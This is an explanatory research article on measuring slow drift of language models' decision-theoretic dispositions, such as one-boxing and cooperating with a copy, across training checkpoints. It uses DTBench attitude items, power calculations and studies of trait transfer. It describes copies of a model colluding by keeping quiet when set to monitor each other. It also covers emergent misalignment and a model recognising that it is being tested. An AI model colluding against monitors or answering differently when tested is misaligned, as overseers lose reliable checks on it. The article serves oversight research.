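# Statistical power for detecting slow erosion of rarely exercised decision-theoretic dispositions in language models

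## Decision-theoretic dispositions and how they are scored

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when outcomes are uncertain. Its rival schools agree about nearly every everyday choice but disagree about a small family of puzzles in which someone has predicted the agent's choice or the agent faces a copy of itself. A language model may have a disposition on such puzzles, meaning a stable tendency to choose or recommend one kind of option in a class of decision problems. Earlier training may have produced this disposition, by design or by accident, and months of further training on programming, mathematics and office work may then weaken it in steps too small to notice. Whether an evaluator detects the change depends on how many questions the evaluator asks and how much the answers vary for unrelated reasons.

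### Newcomb's problem and the copy in the next room

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a version in which a transparent box A holds $1,000 and an opaque box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in box B if she expected the agent to one-box, and left it empty otherwise. Nothing the agent does now can change what the box holds.

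Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the act that causes the best expected outcome. Let p be the agent's probability that box B is full. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000p dollars and two-boxing 1,000,000p + 1,000 dollars. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so CDT recommends taking both boxes.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Learning that one had one-boxed would be strong evidence that the box is full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print $999,000.) Two-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so under EDT the agent should one-box.

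Functional decision theory (FDT) is Yudkowsky and Soares's own proposal. An FDT agent treats its choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would give the best result. The predictor was accurate because she had a good model of the agent, so in effect the same function ran in her model and runs again when the agent chooses. If the function's output were different, her prediction would have been different too. The calculation therefore gives the same result as EDT's, and FDT also one-boxes, but for a different reason.

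The difference can be written in one line of notation per theory. V is the value of the outcome, A is the act, and F is the output of the agent's decision function. The operator do(), introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means setting a variable by hand and updating only what lies downstream of it.

- EDT picks the a with the highest E[V | A = a].
- CDT picks the a with the highest E[V | do(A = a)].
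- FDT picks the a with the highest E[V | do(F = a)], where "downstream" includes whatever else computes the same function.

The second puzzle is a prisoner's dilemma against a copy. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. CDT recommends defecting because it pays $1,000 more whichever choice the twin makes, so two twins who follow CDT each get $1,000. EDT recommends cooperating because one's own cooperation is excellent evidence that the twin will cooperate. FDT also recommends cooperating, because the same decision function determines both choices. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem, with the twin's cooperation corresponding to the full box and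 the extra $1,000 for defecting corresponding to box A.

EDT and FDT sometimes recommend different actions. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) analyses a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and the predictor puts $1 million in the second box if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind even after seeing the million. An EDT agent can already see the contents, so its choice gives it no new evidence about them and it takes both boxes, whereas an FDT agent leaves the $1,000.

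| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Dilemma against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | two-box | two-box | defect |
| EDT | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| FDT | one-box | one-box | cooperate |

Philosophers still disagree about which row of answers is rational. One-boxers point out that EDT agents almost always leave Newcomb's problem as millionaires and CDT agents almost never do. Two-boxers reply that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that losing a rigged game doesn't make the loser irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards the act she predicts, whatever reasoning produced it, and that any agent is free to be predictably a one-boxer.

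EDT also has a problem case, the smoking lesion. In this imaginary world, a lesion both makes people love smoking and gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Textbook EDT advises against smoking because it would be evidence of having the lesion. Some versions of EDT avoid this result, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that those versions two-box in Newcomb's problem. An evaluator who marked any one of these answers as correct would be taking a side in an open dispute.

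### Why training seldom poses such questions, and why developers ask them

Yudkowsky and Soares show that the three theories give identical advice whenever an act correlates only with things it causes. Most of what a model does in training appears to satisfy that condition. When a model repairs a bug, the tests pass or fail because of the code it wrote, not because someone predicted that code. The three expected values in the list above are then equal. We therefore cannot tell from a coding score which of them the model would maximise if they differed, and a reward based on that score does not directly keep the model's answer to Newcomb's problem from changing. Tasks in which agents act on predictions of one another are the exception.

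These situations may become less rare once models are deployed. MacDermott and colleagues observe that people hardly ever meet exact copies of themselves or infallible predictors, whereas anyone who holds a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) can copy or inspect them. They worry about collusion. Several proposals for keeping AI systems honest have agents monitor one another, in the hope that each will find it best to report the others, which amounts to mutual defection. Suppose one copy of a model writes software and a second copy reviews it for sabotage. If both reason as the cooperating twins do, each may keep quiet because it expects the other to do the same.

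Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one language model, makes a similar point more tentatively. Models disposed to EDT might cooperate with each other without direct contact, which could make it harder to use them to monitor each other. The same disposition might make it easier for other agents to cooperate with them. So a move towards EDT could weaken oversight, and a move towards CDT could reduce cooperation that a developer wanted. Erosion therefore means gradual departure, in either direction, from a disposition that earlier training instilled. If training left a model recommending EDT's option on half of a set of questions, a drift to 40% and a drift to 60% would both be erosion of 10 percentage points.

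### DTBench and the attitude score

The largest ready-made set of questions for this purpose is probably DTBench, the Decision Theory Benchmark. The research organisation Epoch AI describes it as 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions from a team at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote the vast majority of them. 407 are capability questions with objectively correct answers, such as what CDT would recommend in a scenario. The other 130 are attitude questions, which test what the model itself favours, such as whether it recommends one-boxing. Decision theories disagree on these, and no answer counts as correct.

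*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) made the capability questions part of a wider index on August 12. Emery Cooper, a second specialist, checked all 407. These questions account for 20% of the index, which also includes two other benchmarks on judging arguments and on logical consistency. The attitude questions don't count toward the index. Epoch AI also charts only the capability score, but its data export includes the share of attitude answers that match EDT.

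That choice makes sense for a measure of skill, but it can miss changes in disposition. Random guessing earns 40% on the capability questions, and Claude Fable 5 already answers 98% of them correctly. A model can still state correctly what each theory recommends after its preference among the theories has changed. Evaluators have to track the attitude items separately to detect that change.

For each item, the evaluator records whether the model chose the option that EDT recommends. The attitude score is the percentage of items on which it did, so a model that answers each item once and picks EDT's option on 78 of the 130 scores 60. Because a model may answer the same question differently on another try, evaluators can sample each item several times. If the model picks EDT's option in seven of ten samples, that item contributes 0.7, and the score is the average over all 130 items, expressed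 as a percentage. A high score is no better than a low one. On items that offer only EDT's and CDT's answers, counting CDT's answers instead would reverse the scale without changing the power of any test.

If EDT and FDT agree on most of the attitude items, a model could shift from one to the other with little change in its attitude score. Anthropic ran the items on Claude Mythos 5 and found 102 transcripts in which the model explicitly worked out what FDT or a close relative would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always chose the shared answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT rather than EDT, and it followed FDT in 10. Anthropic had no expert labels for FDT's answers, so these counts depend on the model's own judgment of what FDT recommends.

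In one of the 12 transcripts, the puzzle involved a letter from a perfect predictor and a possible scandal that would cost $150 million. Paying $100 million would be evidence that there was no scandal but would not prevent one. EDT pays, while CDT and FDT refuse. The model refused, but it also recognized the puzzle from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and reasoned about which answer the question expected. Anthropic acknowledges that awareness of being tested may explain part of the result. An attitude score records what the model recommends when tested, which may differ from what it would do with a real copy of itself.

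Scores also depend on test settings. Anthropic found that agreement with EDT rises with the effort setting, which controls how much computation a model spends on an answer. Comparisons over time have to hold that setting fixed, or its effect will look like a change in disposition.

### A running example, and the terms it needs

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Anthropic calls its checkpoints "snapshots", and the evaluations in its system card come from the final snapshots unless it states otherwise. A final score alone is of little use for detecting erosion, because the evaluator needs an earlier score to compare it with.

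Suppose a developer keeps 21 checkpoints, a baseline and 20 later ones. Each answers all 130 attitude items ten times, which gives 1,300 answers per checkpoint and 27,300 in all. The model's true attitude score falls by half a point from each checkpoint to the next, or 10 points over the whole run. Half a point is a round number chosen for easy arithmetic, not a rate measured in real models. It corresponds to 6.5 of a checkpoint's 1,300 answers. The full 10 points correspond to 130 answers, the number that would change if 13 items flipped completely from EDT's option to another.

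The example also needs an assumption about how consistently the model answers each item. An item's answer rate is the probability that the model picks EDT's option on it in a single sample. At the baseline, these rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so rates near 0 or 1 are as common as rates near 0.5. The baseline score is therefore 50, and the last checkpoint's true score is 40.

The spread of rates across items determines answer noise, the variation between a model's answers when it is asked the same question repeatedly. An item with rate p has a variance of p(1 − p) per answer, which is zero when the model always gives the same answer and peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5. If the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average variance is 1/6. It would be lower for a model that answered more consistently and higher for one that wavered on every item.

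The spread of rates cannot stay perfectly even while the score falls. If every rate shrank by a fifth, for example, the average variance at the last checkpoint would be about 0.187 instead of 0.167. This would raise the final score's standard error by roughly 6%, which is small enough to ignore.

Because of answer noise, two rounds of testing on the same checkpoint will usually give slightly different scores. An evaluator therefore needs a rule for how large a difference must be to raise an alarm, and any such rule can give a false alarm or miss a real change.

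A false alarm is an alarm about a model whose disposition has not changed. At the conventional rate of 5%, an evaluator who tested 100 unchanged models would raise about five false alarms. Power is the probability that a test detects a real shift of a given size. At 80% power, the evaluator would catch about 80 of 100 models that had shifted by that much. For a fixed amount of data, a stricter rule raises fewer false alarms but misses more real shifts.

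The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true shift that a test detects with a stated power, here 80%, at a stated false-alarm rate, here 5%. For two checkpoints in the running example, it is about 4.5 points if answer noise is the only noise and the test is two-sided. If the model's true score drifts by half a point per checkpoint, it will have moved that far from the baseline by the ninth later checkpoint. The same test would still detect a true shift of 2 points about one time in four.

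## Why a disposition can shift while training metrics stay level

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the model does on its current tasks. Ordinary tasks seldom test the model's answer to Newcomb's problem, but the same weights produce both that answer and the model's code, so an update that improves the code can also change the answer. A short calculation gives the size of that side effect.

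### One training step

Write θ for the full list of the model's weights, L(θ) for the training loss and S(θ) for the model's true attitude score. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, is a list with one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. ∇S is the same kind of list for the attitude score. In gradient descent, the simplest form of training, each step moves the weights a short way against the loss gradient:

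θ′ = θ − η∇L

The learning rate η is a small positive number that sets the length of the step. When the weights change only slightly, any smooth function of them changes by roughly the dot product of its gradient with the change. (To take a dot product, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results.) For the attitude score this gives

change in S ≈ ∇S · (θ′ − θ) = −η ∇S · ∇L

The same calculation for the loss gives −η ∇L · ∇L, which can't be positive, so a small step lowers the loss. The attitude score, however, falls if ∇S · ∇L is positive and rises if it is negative.

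The product is exactly zero only if no weight affects both quantities or if all the contributions cancel. Neither is likely in a language model, where the weights that help it read a specification and compare options also help it read a puzzle about two boxes. The side effect of one step may still be tiny, because two unrelated gradients with billions of entries are usually close to perpendicular. The formula leaves out terms in η², which matter for large steps, and most developers use optimisers that rescale each weight's step. Rescaling changes the side effect but doesn't eliminate it.

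To first order, the loss stays level along every direction perpendicular to its gradient, ∇L, and a large model has billions of such directions. The attitude score can change along them while the loss stays the same, and nothing in the next training step then pushes the score back.

The same change in log-odds moves some attitude items more than others. Let p be an item's answer rate and z its log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so items that the model always answers the same way hardly move, and items near 50% move most. If the log-odds of every item fell by 0.6, an item at 50% would drop to about 35%, and an item at 95% only to about 91%. In the running example, p(1 − p) averages 1/6, so this fall would lower the attitude score from 50 to about 40, which is the example's entire drift.

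### Steps that add up and steps that cancel

Suppose each step moves the attitude score by 0.001 point, which is equivalent to about a hundredth of one answer among a checkpoint's 1,300. If all the steps push the same way, 10,000 of them move the score by 10 points. The example has 20 intervals between checkpoints, so the score moves half a point in each interval of 500 steps.

Suppose instead that the sign of each step is random and independent of the others. The variances of the steps then add, so the typical size of the total shift is 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1 point. No test of 130 items could detect a shift that small, and a developer would have little reason to care about it.

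The drift can matter even when training is far from the extreme case. If 55% of the steps push the score down and 45% push it up, the net effect is 1,000 steps' worth, or 1 point, which is ten times the typical random total. The systematic part grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the random part grows only with its square root, so over a long run the movement from even a slight bias becomes larger than the random movement.

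The bias comes from the average gradient over the whole training mix. Each step's gradient is this average plus noise from the small batch of examples used. The noise changes from step to step, so its effect on the attitude score tends to cancel out, but the average gradient's push persists for as long as the mix stays the same and the model is still learning from it. A new mix could reverse the push, and the push also changes as the weights move, so a constant 0.001 point per step is a simplification.

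### Why practice protects a behaviour

By contrast, training corrects damage to a skill that the tasks use all the time. If a step damages the model's ability to write valid Python, later batches that contain Python produce a higher loss, and their gradients push the model back toward writing it correctly. In reinforcement learning, where training makes rewarded attempts more likely, fewer programs pass their tests and the reward drops. The developer sees the higher loss or lower reward on a chart while training corrects the problem.

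A toy model shows how much the frequency of practice matters. Let d be the distance a behaviour has moved, in points. Each step adds a push of 0.001 point, and training undoes a fixed fraction λ of the distance so far:

d′ = d + 0.001 − λd

The drift levels off where the push equals the correction, at 0.001/λ. Suppose, with values invented for illustration, that λ is 0.001 for a behaviour the tasks use often. Its drift levels off at 1 point, however long training goes on. For a behaviour that comes up a thousand times less often, λ is about 0.000001, and the drift after 10,000 steps is 9.95 points, almost what it would be with no correction.

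For practice to preserve a disposition, the score must also depend on the behaviour. Attitude items have no correct answer, so adding them to the training mix would hold the disposition in place only if the developer chose a target and rewarded it.

### Traits that moved through unrelated data

The clearest demonstrations that training can change a trait its data never mention come from subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. They instructed a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded every output that contained anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tuned (further trained) a "student" model on the rest. The student never saw the instruction, but when asked for its favourite animal, it sometimes named the teacher's.

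Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on openly available models, using 10,000 number sequences per dataset and six random seeds for generating the data. They asked each student model 50 questions, 100 times each, and counted how many responses mentioned the target animal. Wolves appeared in 8.9% of responses before training. After fine-tuning on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, the share reached 50.4% in the best setting with the default instructions of Qwen, one of the models.

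Subliminal learning proved fragile in experiments by Nief and colleagues, who fine-tuned models with LoRA. This method freezes the original weights and trains a small added matrix, whose "rank" limits how complex the change can be. As the rank increased, the effect first grew and then shrank, peaking at rank 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. They found no effect for dolphins at any rank, or for any animal they tried with Llama 3.1. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the weights.

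The effect also depended on the wording around the question. A student trained with Qwen's default instructions named wolves in 50.4% of responses when tested with the same instructions, but in 12.9% when tested with none. Nief and colleagues recovered most of the effect by switching on the added matrices only at the word "Qwen" in those instructions. An evaluator who tests a model under different standing instructions from those used in training could therefore miss a real change.

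These results support the first-order argument in principle, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary training than the headline effect suggests. The teacher's trait was strong and deliberately instilled, and training all the weights removed the effect on open models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, but OpenAI doesn't publish how that service trains models, so outsiders can't tell whether the same explanation applies.

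Betley and colleagues reported a related finding, emergent misalignment, in 2025. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave broadly. In the best-known case, training a model to write insecure code led it to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In terms of the formula, the gradient of the narrow task had a large dot product with the gradient of a much wider disposition. But insecure code is objectionable in itself, whereas correct code and tidy spreadsheets have no obvious connection to one-boxing.

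### Opinions that spread beyond the questions in the data

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the case of an attitude score, because it measures answers to multiple-choice questions that have no correct answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues took survey questions that the majorities of two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, answer differently. They used half of the questions for training, each in 25 reworded versions, and held out the rest. For each pair of groups, they made 11 training sets in which the share of answers from one group ran from 0% to 100%. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion weights and recorded an agreement score, which is the percentage of answers matching the first group among those that matched either group.

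On the questions that training covered, the models exaggerated the mixture. Over the 11 training sets, they averaged 30 to 37 points from an even score of 50, while a model that copied the mixture would average 27. On the questions left out of training, the scores moved in the same direction but less far, averaging 9 to 26 points from 50. Some of that distance is chance, since each set held only 52 to 100 questions, and models trained on an even mixture still scored anywhere from 29 to 67 on the uncovered ones. Letting the models reason before answering reduced the shift on uncovered questions.

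These shifts didn't show up in task scores. Liu and colleagues ran the trained models on eight benchmarks, including school mathematics, science questions and instruction following, and found no systematic relation between a model's scores and the opinions in its training data. Even mixing in five general knowledge questions for every opinion example only slightly reduced how much the models exaggerated the mixture of opinions.

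That training data did contain opinions, so the shifts spread from some questions to others. A second experiment removed the opinions. Liu and colleagues chose pairs of teacher models with opposite leanings and had each model answer 5,000 ordinary task questions from each of three sets: fill-in-the-blank sentences, exam questions and school mathematics. They then trained smaller student models on those answers and measured the gap between two students that differed only in which teacher had supplied the answers.

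| Models | Gap on covered questions (points) | Gap on uncovered questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers, Llama-3.1-8B | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| Students, Llama-3.2-3B | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Students, Qwen3-1.7B | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Students, OLMo-2-1B | 5.6 | 3.8 |

Between 2% and 9% of the teachers' gap transferred to the students on covered questions, and between 3% and 13% on uncovered ones. The gap was positive for every student model, every type of task and every pair of groups. It also transferred between model families, since only one of the three students was a Llama.

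If each student in a pair accounts for half the gap between them, it moved only 0.5 to 2.8 points from a neutral model. In the running example, the minimum detectable effect between two checkpoints is about 4.5 points, and a test would detect a 2.8-point shift only about 40% of the time.

The experiment has two weaknesses. First, the teachers were poor at the tasks, so some students lost skill as well. The Qwen students' accuracy on school mathematics fell from 68.9% to 29.6%, which a developer would have noticed, though it wouldn't have pointed to a change in opinions. Second, the models had apparently learned, at least in part, to prefer certain option numbers rather than certain opinions. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, the agreement score in most cases moved the opposite way as the mixture changed. Option numbers alone can't account for the transfer,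 because students also picked up the teachers' leanings from exam questions with lettered options and from free-form mathematics. Even so, an evaluator who always lists an attitude item's options in the same order could mistake a new preference for the first option for a move towards CDT.

### What outcome rewards leave free

Much of the training in the running example would be reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct result. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) examines how such a reward affects the text a model writes while reasoning. Sullivan and Koller use "language drift" to mean that this text moves away from the way people write, and they measure it by comparing the model's probabilities for each text with those of human writers.

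The reward depends on the probability of a correct answer, summed over every line of reasoning that might lead to it, so the reasoning can become arbitrarily strange as long as the answers stay correct. Sullivan and Koller prove that a sequence of checkpoints whose reward never falls can drift without limit. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example responses, limits drift because the examples include the reasoning and the loss rises when the model departs from it. The theorem shows that the reward permits unlimited drift, but not how much a real run will produce.

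Researchers trained three small models of 1 to 1.5 billion weights on school mathematics, separately by reinforcement learning and by supervised fine-tuning, with five random seeds each. Other models then read the first part of each reasoning text, without the question, and guessed the answer it was leading to. For Llama and Gemma, the texts were harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, even when checkpoints from the two methods had similar accuracy. Models with similar accuracy therefore behaved differently, at least in how they worded their reasoning.

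Qwen showed almost no such difference. Before training, it often reached an answer and then kept writing more questions, so about two-thirds of its gain came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn how to solve the problems, and they drifted more. This fits the first-order picture, in which more learning means more movement in the weights, but three small models and one dataset are not enough to establish it.

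Llama and Gemma runs that started from the same model and differed only in random seed were also harder for one another to read than the supervised runs were. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifted in its own direction. This gives evaluators a reason to test for movement both towards and away from EDT. The parallel with attitudes is imperfect, however, because a model writes reasoning on every task, even though the reward ignores its style, but never answers Newcomb's problem in a training mix without decision puzzles.

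### Evidence that values stay put

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed models through training and reached a more reassuring conclusion about its later stages. They drew 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, from a collection of prompts by people in 75 countries, turning statements into questions where necessary. Each checkpoint answered every question five times, and GPT-4o judged how far each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic.

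Supervised fine-tuning set the models' stances early in the process. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on real chatbot conversations became 38 points more likely to take a neutral stance on immigration within the first 9% of that training stage. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, became 15 points more likely to support immigration. Neither dataset was designed to teach values. Bhatia and colleagues saw no loss of ability on standard benchmarks, so this half of their study is another case of stances shifting while scores held up.

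The next stage, preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of responses so that the preferred one becomes more likely. Bhatia and colleagues tried three methods on two popular datasets of such pairs and describe the effect on stances as "minimal to no value drift", but the shifts in their table vary by method. On climate change, one method raised the share of supportive answers by 27 points and another by 20, while the third moved no stance on any of the table's three topics by more than 13. Shifts of that size are small only compared with the largest changes during supervised fine-tuning. By that standard, an erosion of 10 points, the entire drift in the running example, could be mistaken for stability.

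Their explanation is that the two responses in a typical pair express the same values and differ in style, such as length or tone. They tested this by generating 9,453 pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. Training on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, raised support for immigration by 53 points when the supportive response was preferred. Another method, PPO, still hardly moved the stance, probably because its loss includes a penalty for departing from the starting model. Loosening the penalty allowed larger shifts.

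### What would reconcile the findings

The formula for a single training step explains much of the disagreement. In supervised fine-tuning, every example pushes the model towards whatever its text expresses. In DPO, the gradient for a pair is proportional to the gradient for the preferred response minus the gradient for the rejected one. If both responses favour immigration equally, their effects on the model's stance mostly cancel, but if they take opposing stances, the effects reinforce each other. Common preference data would then leave values unchanged because the paired responses differ little in the values they express. That would not show whether the values would resist training that did push on them.

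Liu and colleagues' results fit this reading. A model trained on an even mixture of party opinions had an agreement score of 53 after DPO on another even mixture, but 75 when 60% of the preferred answers came from Democrats. Models that already leaned strongly one way kept most of that leaning after DPO on an even mixture, but lost it every time after a second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly even data. The learning rate may explain part of that difference, since it was 40 times higher for supervised fine-tuning than for DPO.

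The order of training also matters. Liu and colleagues gave finished models 40 further examples of the opposing group's answers and tested them on different questions. Among Qwen models, 20% of answers flipped when later training had kept the model's first leaning, compared with 55% when later training had changed it. If a developer trains a model towards EDT late, after an earlier leaning towards CDT, the new disposition may therefore be easier to undo than its attitude score suggests.

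None of this shows whether months of task training push consistently on decision-theoretic dispositions. Someone with access to the weights could estimate this directly by computing ∇S on the attitude items at a checkpoint and taking its dot product with the loss gradients of a few hundred task batches. We would expect drift if the product's sign were consistent, and almost none if it changed at random. One could also run a version of the teacher experiment, training one copy of a model on task answers from a teacher that leans towards EDT and another on answers from a teacher that leans towards CDT, at the learning rate and for the length of a real run, and then comparing their attitude scores. If the scores stayed nearly equal while the two teachers differed widely, the disposition would be about as durable as Bhatia and colleagues' conclusion suggests.

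## How large the measured shifts in decision-theoretic attitudes are

The most direct measurement comes from an experiment on Moonshot AI's language model Kimi K2.6. After researchers trained it in August 2026 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself, it favoured causal decision theory (CDT) more often, even on abstract questions. Released models have favoured CDT less often as they have grown more capable, and nobody knows why.

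### Seventy steps of training against a copy

The research note *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* lists 32 training prompts. Each is a prisoner's dilemma against another instance of the same model reading the same prompt. In one, two stallholders at a fair each post either the standard price or a slashed one. If both hold the standard price, each gets 1 point, and if both slash, each gets nothing. If only one slashes, that stallholder gets 2 points and the other loses 1. Other prompts build the same choice into odder tasks, such as writing a haiku that may or may not mention a river, and some raise the reward for defecting alone to 10 points. The researchers kept words such as "cooperate" and "Newcomb" out of the prompts, but Kimi still reliably recognised the set-up.

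At each training step, Kimi answered every prompt 16 times, for 512 answers in all. Each answer's score was the average number of points its choice would earn against the other 15 answers to the same prompt. The researchers subtracted the group's average score and reinforced each answer according to the difference, so answers above the average became more likely and answers below it less likely. They used LoRA and stopped when training converged, after 70 steps and 35,840 answers.

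Suppose 12 of the 16 answers cooperate. Each cooperating answer is paired with 11 other cooperators and 4 defectors, so it scores (11 − 4)/15 = 0.47. Each defecting answer is paired with 12 cooperators and 3 other defectors, so it scores 24/15 = 1.6. The group average is 0.75, so training reinforces defection and discourages cooperation.

The same thing happens with any mixture. If k answers cooperate, a defector's points add up to 2k and a cooperator's to (k − 1) − (16 − k) = 2k − 17, so the defector is always 17 points ahead, or 1.13 points per opponent. Only a group whose 16 answers all match produces no push, because every answer then scores the average. The group's average score per opponent falls from 1 when everyone cooperates to 0 when everyone defects.

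Some readers of the note objected that a training method that lowers its own reward must be broken. The researchers replied that standard reinforcement learning improves each answer as if the other copies' behaviour were fixed, and that the trained Kimi would outscore the original against the same opponent. The result depends on how the developer assigns rewards. If both players received the pair's total, mutual cooperation would earn 2 points, a lone defection 1 and mutual defection 0, so training would favour cooperation. The researchers think AI companies probably use such team rewards when they train a model to work alongside copies of itself.

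### Why reinforcement learning may favour CDT

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), proved a more general result for agents that estimate the reward for each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the agent's probability p of one-boxing, and the opaque box is full with that probability. The opaque box holds 10 when full, and the visible box always holds 5. The average reward is 10p for one-boxing and 10p + 5 for two-boxing, so the estimates favour two-boxing at every value of p. But the agent's overall average is 5 + 5p, which falls from 10 to 5 as the agent goes from always one-boxing to always two-boxing.

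Bell and colleagues showed that if such an agent settles on a fixed policy, the policy must be "ratifiable", meaning that every action the agent takes is the best one available, given that it follows that policy. Always two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy in this problem. The proof assumes that the agent's estimates become accurate for every action, which in practice requires it to keep trying them all. An agent that never tries two-boxing can go on one-boxing indefinitely, much as a group of 16 cooperating answers does not push Kimi to change.

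The theorem doesn't directly cover the method used on Kimi, which reinforces whole answers instead of estimating the value of each action. But the same reasoning applies, because all 16 answers in a group come from the same weights and so from the same probability of cooperating. Their scores can differ only because of the action each one took.

It is less obvious that a model trained to defect should also endorse CDT in a philosophical discussion. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues suggested in 2024, in the paper that introduced DTBench, that language models might generalise this way. Alex Mallen argued in 2026, on Redwood Research's blog, that reward-seeking models, which choose actions in order to score well in training, probably will. Reinforcement learning strengthens such a model's choice when the action caused a high score, so a model that reasons about what will score well learns to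 give CDT's answer.

EDT can also recommend defecting, however, so defection isn't proof of CDT. The researchers point out that EDT's recommendation depends on what the model believes about itself, since a model that samples its answers may cooperate on one try and defect on the next. If Kimi knew that it always makes the same choice on a given prompt, but not which choice, its own cooperation would show that its twin cooperates too, and EDT would recommend cooperating. If it instead considered every cooperation rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, cooperating once would raise its estimate of the twin's rate to 2/3, and defecting would lower it to 1/3. The expected payoff would be 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of a point for cooperating and 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 for defecting, so EDT would recommend defecting. The attitude items are therefore better evidence of a change in outlook than the defection itself.

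### What moved in Kimi's answers

The researchers compared one answer from Kimi to each of DTBench's 130 attitude items before training with one answer after it. Kimi switched from EDT's option to CDT's on 24 items, from CDT's to EDT's on 2, and from neither theory's option to CDT's on 1. The net loss of 22 EDT answers is about 32% of the items on which Kimi originally chose the option only EDT recommends. It lowers the attitude score by about 17 points.

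If training had made no difference, a flip in either direction would have been equally likely, and the chance of at least 24 of the 26 flips going towards CDT would have been about 5 in a million, in line with the reported p-value. The size of the shift is much less certain than its direction. If the 130 items are independent, the 95% interval for the shift runs from about 10 to 24 points.

Only two items moved towards EDT, so Kimi apparently answers most items far more consistently than in the running example. In that example, answer rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so two single answers to the same item differ a third of the time. About 43 of the 130 items would therefore flip by chance alone, roughly half in each direction.

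The change extended well beyond the kind of problem Kimi had practised, prisoner's dilemmas against copies, which made up only 3 of the 24 items. Of the rest, 7 involved a predictor, 8 involved several parties, 3 were stag hunts (games in which cooperating benefits a player only if the others cooperate too) and 3 were abstract questions. Kimi still answered just under 90% of the capability questions correctly, and the researchers found any loss of skill hard to distinguish from sampling noise. A developer who tracked only the capability score would therefore probably have missed the change.

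The researchers also asked Kimi to name the correct decision theory. Over 1,000 samples, it chose CDT 3.4 times as often after training as before. Its other answers were mostly FDT or a close relative, updateless decision theory, and seldom EDT. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT 100 times out of 100, so this measure can't detect a further shift toward FDT in either model.

One attitude item received far more samples than the rest. It cites a 2013 survey of the internet forum LessWrong, whose users preferred one-boxing to two-boxing by about nine to one, and asks whether the model, taking this into account, agrees more with EDT or with CDT. Kimi chose CDT in 118 of 997 answers before training (11.8%) and in 253 of 998 afterwards (25.4%), a rise of 13.5 percentage points (95% margin about ±3.4). Comparing one answer before training with one after would usually have missed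 this shift, because at those rates the two answers agree 69% of the time, flip to CDT 22% of the time and flip to EDT 9% of the time. In the single-answer comparison, this item still counted as EDT after training.

The measured shift also depended on the question's wording, at 90 percentage points with one wording and zero with another. Before training, Kimi never agreed in 20 tries that it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, and afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20. But when the researchers asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, Kimi said no all 20 times, both before and after training. In its reasoning, it persuaded itself of the forum's view that cooperation is rational.

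### How far this bounds slow erosion

A fall of 17 points in 70 steps is about a quarter of a point per step, some 240 times the 0.001 point per step assumed earlier for ordinary training, although steps in different training recipes aren't strictly comparable. The 17-point fall is also nearly four times the 4.5-point minimum detectable effect in the running example, and larger than the example's entire 10-point drift.

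Ordinary training would rarely push a model's attitudes this hard, because here every prompt posed the same dilemma and every group with mixed answers favoured the same choice. The researchers chose this design to make the effect easy to observe, and they say they have no good estimate of its size in the training that companies actually do. The result is best read as a rough upper bound on slow erosion.

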